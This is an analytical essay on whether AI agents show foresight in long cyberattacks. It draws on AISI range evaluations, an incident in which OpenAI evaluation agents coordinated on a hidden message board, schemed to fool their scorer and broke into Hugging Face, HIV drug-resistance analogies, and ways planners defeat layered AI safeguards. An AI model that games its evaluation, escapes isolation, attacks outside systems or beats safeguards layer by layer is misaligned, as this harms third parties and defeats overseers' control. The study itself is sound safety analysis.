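The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses simulated company networks called ranges to see whether AI agents can sustain a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

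AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower". In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder range.

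| Range | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

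If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, completing three attempts in ten would mean getting past each step about 96 per cent of the time. The steps are not equally hard, but the figure gives an idea of the reliability needed to complete such a chain.

The agents could probably see much of their progress on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts build ranges like this one as sequences of weaknesses, each leading to the next. An agent that obtains a working password or reaches another machine can usually tell. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones and score an attempt by the milestones it reaches. That score is for the evaluators, but an attacker would notice reaching several of the milestones anyway.

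With ten options per step, 32 steps with no feedback would allow 10^32 sequences. If the agent can see when each step is correct, it needs at most 320 trials. Mistakes also did little to set the agents back, because The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The range is therefore more like a long staircase than a valley, and an agent can get far by persisting. The models kept getting further as AISI let them process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt.

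The agents still needed knowledge to pick a few sensible options from the thousands a computer network offers, and they had to remember how an early discovery might be useful later. The results do not separate these abilities well. One openly available model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that the record of completed steps isn't enough to tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

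### A network with no planted route

Zero Energy is better evidence of foresight, because AISI did not deliberately put a route into it. The range had stronger protections than The Last Ones, and an agent had to gain control of a research network without being given a login. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents received no guidance beyond this objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

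An experiment makes no immediate progress toward the objective. It is useful only for what the agent can do with the answer, so a searcher that values each action by its immediate result has no reason to run one. If AISI's description of the attempts is right, the agents chose actions for their later use at least some of the time. They also did this over many hours, with the median successful attempt taking GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

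The agents could probably still see partial progress in places, since an experiment has a result and access to a new system is easy to recognize. But no one had arranged a sequence of steps for them to find. The consistency of the outcome is also evidence against luck. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two newer models succeeded in all 23 attempts that ran to completion.

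Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The range had automatic protection software but no security team, so an agent could fail repeatedly without anyone shutting it out. A configuration error also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. An attacker who had to stay unnoticed would face a real valley, because every failed experiment might end the attempt. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could plan around that risk.

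### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation unrelated to the company. OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The account below follows *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

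In the ExploitGym evaluation, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used in this way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

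Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that there would be a second check on how they had obtained it. Most of the work on the board over the following days went into projects to fool this check. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about how the scoring worked.

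Agents could easily see partial successes on the board, and these drew more of them into the attack. One agent found working login credentials on July 10 and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Later that day, another agent became able to run its own programs on the server, and the group moved further into the company's systems. Each advance brought an intermediate reward in the form of access, though not a higher task score, and the board made that access available to every agent.

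The agents' reasons for joining the attack suggest that they were pursuing a promising lead more than carrying out a plan whose last step they knew. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them get either, and hoped to come across something useful.

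Other projects on the board required more foresight. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not observe its own scoring. Some agents left behind a small program to send information about the scorer to the board after they stopped. This brought them no benefit and risked spoiling their own results. Others agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to attack to test whether a modified version would replace it, even though this would almost certainly make them fail.

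These agents accepted a loss because of what others might later do with the result, which blind local search never does. This resembles stochastic tunneling, except that in a population the few individuals in the valley are there by accident. On the board, coordinating agents recruited volunteers who had little working time left, and what the volunteers learned stayed available after they stopped. For many volunteers the loss was also small, because they had already seen their flag and believed the check would disqualify them anyway. Recruiters used this as an argument.

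The incident also shows how badly a wrong model can mislead a planner. The second check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the evaluation, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have received full marks. The valley the agents spent days trying to cross existed only in their model. A reinforcement learning process that tried such a submission would have been rewarded immediately. The agents had little chance to discover their mistake, because those that submitted were no longer there to report the result.

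Several of the agents' other plans had similar problems. They prepared modified versions of the target programs but never got them loaded, and Wijk and colleagues think it plausible that the plan could never have worked. Agents also tried to predict when their working environments would reset, but other agents soon showed that the predictions were wrong. The investigators had not seen the agents find a general way to deceive the scorer by July 13, the end of the period they examined. Early on July 12, many agents had abruptly stopped, for reasons the investigators could not determine.

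These conclusions are less certain than the level of detail suggests. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They warn that the agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

### Foresight or a familiar recipe?

A skeptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the agents planned. Language models are trained on many descriptions of attacks, and most steps in a simulated network are of types that security professionals have written about for years. An agent might recall known sequences and try them one at a time until one works. Such an agent would be Gregorian but not Popperian, because the foresight would belong to the people who first worked out the sequences.

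The objection fits The Last Ones fairly well, since experts built its chain from weaknesses they understood, but it fits Zero Energy less well. The agents had no internet access during that test, though they could still have drawn on what they remembered from training. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI concluded that the agents had carried out "original and experimental security research". AISI's evaluators know the field and had the records, but an outsider can't easily check whether a technique was new or merely obscure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May, so training may have reinforced that part of the behavior. The investigators were not asked to examine this possibility.

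Recombining known steps can also require planning. The planner has to notice that the result of one step satisfies the conditions of another, and in a new network the right order may be one that nobody has written down. An agent that only recalls sequences should fail when a route needs a link that no one has described, while a planner with a good model should sometimes work it out.

An invented environment would distinguish foresight from memory better than a realistic one. Researchers could build a network whose machines follow invented rules, like the puzzle language of Sun and colleagues, so that agents could not have learned the answers in training. To test for foresight, they would also have to hide partial progress from the agents and penalize early mistakes. If agents still found routes of six or eight steps in far fewer attempts than trial and error needs, memory and persistence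 would be poor explanations.

Another test is to take away the final reward. Psychologists have long used a version of this test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant and see whether the rat still presses. A rat that presses out of habit continues for a while, whereas one that presses to get the food stops. Researchers could tell an agent that the last step of a familiar route is now blocked and watch whether it still takes the first step, which leaves it worse off at first.

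Something close to this happened by chance on the agents' message board. The agent that first proposed the programs for reporting on the scorer had prepared one that was also meant to test a way of tampering with the scoring. Shortly before submitting it, the agent estimated that the tampering would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent to its own task, and then deleted the program.

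## Can a defence rely on attackers needing several changes at once?

A defence can rely on the need for several changes at once against an attacker without foresight, but only if no part of the attack helps by itself anywhere the attacker can reach. The best-tested example is the treatment of HIV. The virus cannot plan, but it mutates so fast that it soon became resistant to the first drugs. Since the mid-1990s, patients have usually received three drugs together, and a fatal infection has become a chronic one. Resistance still sometimes develops, and how it does so shows where such a defence is weak.

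### The arithmetic of three drugs

When HIV infects a cell, it copies its RNA into DNA and makes mistakes. Mansky and Temin (1995), in *Lower In Vivo Mutation Rate of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1*, measured about 3.4 × 10^-5 mutations per base per round of copying in cultured cells, 10 to 20 times fewer than expected from tests on the isolated copying enzyme. A later measurement gave a lower rate, 1.4 × 10^-5. A single mutation is often enough for strong resistance to a drug, but it has to put one particular base in one particular place, so 10^-5 is a reasonable round figure for the chance of that mutation in each round of copying.

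An untreated patient produces about ten billion virus particles a day. Most never infect a cell, and the mutations arise when one does, so the number of newly infected cells matters more. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* puts it at about 10^8 a day. The expected daily number of cells in which *k* particular mutations arise together is therefore

10^8 × (10^-5)^k

The table also shows how many infected cells carry the mutations at any moment before treatment. This number is larger because mutants persist until selection removes them. It is based on an assumed 10^8 infected cells and a fitness disadvantage of 5 per cent for each mutation, which means that one cell in 5,000 carries any given mutation.

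| Particular mutations | Arising together, per day | Cells carrying them before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 (one every 100 days) | 4 |
| 3 | 10^-7 (one every 27,000 years) | 0.0008 |

Two drugs would be a weak barrier on these assumptions, because about four cells would resist both before the first dose. With three drugs, only about one patient in 1,250 would have a cell that resisted all three. Bovier and colleagues proved that a similar pattern holds for valleys of any length, with each further step into the valley multiplying the number of mutants by roughly the mutation rate.

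The figures are rough, because several different mutations can defeat the same drug and many infected cells leave no descendants. They also depend on how doctors choose the drugs. According to *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, doctors combine drugs so that a mutation that gives resistance to one gives none to the other two.

### Resistance under one drug and under three

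Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly all patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks. *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV* reports that a patient's chance of developing resistance in a year of treatment fell from over 80 per cent in the early 1990s to under 10 per cent in the early 2010s.

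The number of drugs is only part of the explanation. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, compared treatments given between 1989 and 2013. The share of patients whose virus was still suppressed after a year ranged from 5 per cent on AZT alone to 100 per cent on one three-drug combination. But effectiveness improved gradually, and some three-drug combinations did much worse than others. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that HIV can always overcome two drugs but almost never three.

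A clinical trial shows how much the choice of drugs matters. All patients took lamivudine and stavudine, plus either nelfinavir or a boosted form of lopinavir. Within two years, 79 of the 327 patients on nelfinavir (24 per cent) had resistant virus, compared with 19 of the 326 on lopinavir (6 per cent).

Of the 79 resistant cases, 35 were resistant to one drug, always lamivudine, 36 to two, and only eight to all three. If the virus had needed three mutations at once, all 79 should have been resistant to all three drugs. The counts fit the results of *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, in which Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2014) followed the virus within patients over time and found that resistance mutations usually took over one at a time. Partial resistance therefore already gave the virus an advantage somewhere in the body.

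Better treatments seem to have made useful mutations scarce. When such mutations are common, several lineages acquire them at once and the population stays diverse, but when they are rare, the descendants of a single virus take over and diversity falls. In the 2016 paper, each additional resistance mutation was associated with a loss of about 14 per cent of genetic diversity under one effective class of treatments, but only about 4 per cent under a less effective class. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2017, *Correction*) later found errors in 140 of the 6,717 sequences, but these did not substantially change the conclusions.

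### How a leak lets each mutation pay alone

Suppose 100,000 cells a day become infected in a sanctuary, a part of the body that neither of two drugs reaches. A virus that resists both drugs could spread from there to the rest of the body. If both mutations must arise in the same cell at once, the average wait is 100,000 days, or 274 years. Tunneling, in which a lineage with one mutation acquires the second before dying out, shortens the wait to about seven years if each mutation alone reduces fitness by 5 per cent.

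Now add a small region that only the first drug reaches. A virus that resists this drug can grow there, and suppose it infects 1,000 cells a day. The first mutation arises in the sanctuary about once a day. Once the mutants have settled in the small region, the second mutation follows after about 100 days. If *N* and *n* are the daily infections in the two places and μ is the mutation rate, the leak changes the wait from

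1 / (N × μ × μ)

to

1 / (N × μ) + 1 / (n × μ)

The total is about 101 days, leaving out the time the virus needs to move and grow and the mutants that die out on the way. The virus no longer needs both changes at once, because it can acquire one and keep it until the other arises.

Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues (2015) modeled this process, including the movement, in *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy*. Their simulated patients had a sanctuary of 100,000 cells and a region of ten million cells that both drugs reached. Treatment failed when a virus resistant to both drugs colonized the large region. Without a region that only one drug reached, single mutants kept arising in the sanctuary and losing to the original virus, which is fitter there. In a patient with such a region, of 50,000 cells, single mutants settled there and later produced the double mutant.

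A short calculation gives the size at which the leak starts to matter. If each mutation costs *s*, about μ/s of the viruses in the sanctuary carry one particular mutation and (μ/s)² carry both. Viruses reach each region in proportion to its size. The direct route needs a double mutant to reach the large region, whereas the stepwise route needs only a single mutant to reach the small one. If treatment lasts long enough, the second step then follows comparatively fast. The stepwise route is therefore the more common one if

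size of single-drug region / size of double-drug region > μ/s

With a mutation rate of 10^-5 and a fitness penalty of 5 per cent, the threshold is one part in 5,000, or 2,000 cells out of ten million. At 50,000 cells, the stepwise route is about 25 times faster than the direct one. A defence can therefore cover more than 99 per cent of the body and still have most of its failures arise in the remainder.

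A drug combination can also be reduced to a single drug for a time. Drugs leave the body at different speeds, so after a few missed doses the longest-lasting one may be the only one still working. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues cite studies in which starting patients on one drug before adding another, or rotating antibiotics, had a similar effect.

The drug that fails first is often the one that reaches further or lasts longer than its partners, because it ends up working alone, and resistance to it then gives the virus an advantage. In the trial, that drug was probably lamivudine. To protect it, doctors have to pair it with better drugs, and boosted lopinavir lasts longer and reaches more of the body than nelfinavir.

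Extending one drug's reach can backfire for the same reason. It shrinks the sanctuary but creates a region where that drug works alone. In the simulations, resistance evolved fastest when the sanctuary and the single-drug region were about equal in size. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues recommend eliminating sanctuaries completely if possible. Otherwise, it can be better to use drugs that reach the same places, even if a small area stays unprotected.

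### How good is the evidence for leaks?

Drug levels vary within the body, but it is harder to show that this variation causes the resistance doctors see. Feder and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,500 patients on the trial's nelfinavir treatment for up to ten years. Simulations with missed doses reproduced the order of the mutations and their appearance one at a time. But 95.3 per cent of the simulated patients who had no resistance after the first year stayed healthy for all ten, whereas real patients continue to develop resistance after five years or more. Simulations with uneven drug penetration reproduced this continuing risk as well, but only for lamivudine.

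Some clinical evidence also counts against the simplest version of the theory. In one study, patients stopping treatment took extra short-lived drugs so that a long-lasting drug would not be the only one still active, but this did not change their risk of resistance.

Tuberculosis suggests that a weak layer of defence, like a missing one, can let an attacker benefit from one change at a time. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes patients in whom only a minority of the infected sites had a single effective drug. Resistance was higher where several drugs were all present at low concentrations. At low doses, a mutation that weakens the effect of one drug may help the bacteria even though the others are present. Kepler and Perelson (1998) found a related effect in a model of HIV, in *Drug concentration heterogeneity facilitates the evolution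 of drug resistance*. When the drug level was the same everywhere, resistance evolved only in a narrow range of concentrations, but that range was considerably wider with two connected compartments at different drug levels.

### Epidemics and crops

A pathogen can also cross a valley over a chain of infections. Cárdenas, Corredor and Santos-Vega (2022), in *Genomic epidemiological models describe pathogen evolution across fitness valleys*, simulated a pathogen spreading among 1,000 hosts. The pathogen needed eight mutations to become drug-resistant, and every partial combination was less fit than the original. After a period of evolution, a drug killed all pathogens except the fully resistant ones.

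The drug eradicated the pathogen where transmission was high, but was only half as effective where transmission was low. With frequent transmission, the original strain soon reached hosts that carried partial mutants and outcompeted them. With rare transmission, the mutants often had a host to themselves and could keep changing. But if transmission was too rare, the pathogen tended to die out. Short valleys were easier to cross when transmission was high, because more infections produced more mutants.

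The model is idealized, and the resistant strain had other advantages besides surviving the drug. Still, the result is a concern for eradication campaigns, because they create these conditions as they succeed. More generally, half-finished attacks can last longer where nothing better competes with them.

Farmers use the same principle as HIV doctors when they plant crops that make two insecticidal toxins. In 2003 Jian-Zhou Zhao and colleagues reported a greenhouse experiment with diamondback moths on broccoli that carried one or two toxin genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. To speed up evolution, they started with high frequencies of the resistance genes, about 10 per cent for one toxin and 20 per cent for the other. If a moth needs two copies of a gene to resist a toxin, 1 per cent of the moths would resist the first toxin and 4 per cent the second, but only one in 2,500 would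 resist both. Over 24 generations, resistance to the two-toxin plants evolved significantly more slowly than resistance to single-toxin plants grown side by side.

The group reported in 2005 that the advantage shrinks if farmers grow single-toxin and two-toxin plants together. Moths exposed to both types adapted to the two-toxin plants faster than moths exposed only to two-toxin plants. The single-toxin plants were like a region that only one drug reaches.

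### When layers multiply the attacker's work

These cases suggest four conditions under which each added layer multiplies the work of an attacker without foresight:

- The layers fail independently, so an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
- No single change defeats two layers.
- A partly successful attack earns nothing and looks the same as a complete failure.
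- All the layers are in place from the start, everywhere the attacker can go.

Suppose a defence has three layers and a random attempt has one chance in 1,000 of beating each. The next table shows the average number of attempts an attacker needs.

| Situation | Attempts |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 1 billion |
| The attacker can beat one layer separately and keep the gain | 1 million |
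| One attempt in 100,000 beats all three layers through a shared weakness | 100,000 |
| The attacker can beat every layer separately and keep each gain | 3,000 |

A fourth layer would raise the first number to a trillion and the last to 4,000. The new layer would not change the shared weakness unless it happened to cover it.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) applies combination therapy to protecting a system for rating scientists' work from people who manipulate their scores. It borrows from medicine the use of drugs without cross-resistance and the warning against periods or places in which only one drug works. It also describes pairs of drugs that do better than independent layers, because a bacterium that becomes resistant to one becomes more sensitive to the other. In a defence built this way, an attacker's first success would make the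 next layer harder to beat. But the trade-off can disappear, and bacteria sometimes become resistant to both drugs.

### Layered safeguards on AI systems

Developers of AI systems also combine safeguards. They often filter users' requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones and filter its answers. There is far less evidence about how these layers fail together than about how HIV drugs do, but developers can check for the same conditions.

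It is doubtful that similar layers fail independently. If the filters are themselves language models trained on similar text, a request that one misreads may also mislead the others. Multiplying their separate error rates then makes the defence look much stronger than it is. Layers that run on the same computer, like the seven keys to MIRI's password file, could also all be defeated by compromising that computer.

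Even with independent layers, the odds against an attacker may not multiply if feedback lets the attacker defeat one layer at a time. In 2025 Ian McKenzie and colleagues built and tested filters around a language model. Their strongest filters reduced the success rate of several existing attacks to zero on a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack they developed in stages, against one component after another, succeeded 71 per cent of the time. Developers can make such attacks harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, as the silent lock does.

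The last condition is hard to meet because developers often add a safeguard after someone has beaten the previous ones. This resembles giving drugs one after another, or Charles Ofria's repairs to his test in Avida. Attackers can also work out part of an attack on an older version of a product that stays available with fewer safeguards, then use it on the better-protected version. The same problem could arise in training if a model learns to get past one monitor before its developers switch on another.

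### Why a planner weakens the protection

The four conditions limit what an attacker can gain from attempts on the real system, but they do much less to limit what it can learn elsewhere. Suppose a planner obtains a copy of each of the three layers in the example. It can beat each copy separately in about 1,000 trials, or 3,000 in all, then combine the results and attack the real system once. This works even if the real system leaks nothing, because the copies, like single-drug regions, let each part of the attack succeed alone.

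A planner can also easily keep an unfinished attack on file until someone finds the missing step, whereas a virus with only one of the mutations usually dies out. And a virus reaches a poorly protected part of the body only by chance, but a planner can look for weak protection or wait until a safeguard is switched off for maintenance.

Two kinds of protection hold up better against attackers who can plan. The first is a randomly chosen key that differs in every installation, since even an attacker who fully understands the system's design doesn't know the key. The second is withholding feedback. A planner can be wrong about the real system, and without feedback its mistakes are harder to correct, as happened with the OpenAI agents that tried to fool a check that did not exist.

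Layers that rely on the attacker's ignorance lose most of their value against an attacker that can plan. If a planner correctly predicts how to beat each layer 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets past three layers on 73 per cent of its attempts. A fourth layer lowers that to 66 per cent, whereas it would multiply a blind attacker's work by 1,000.
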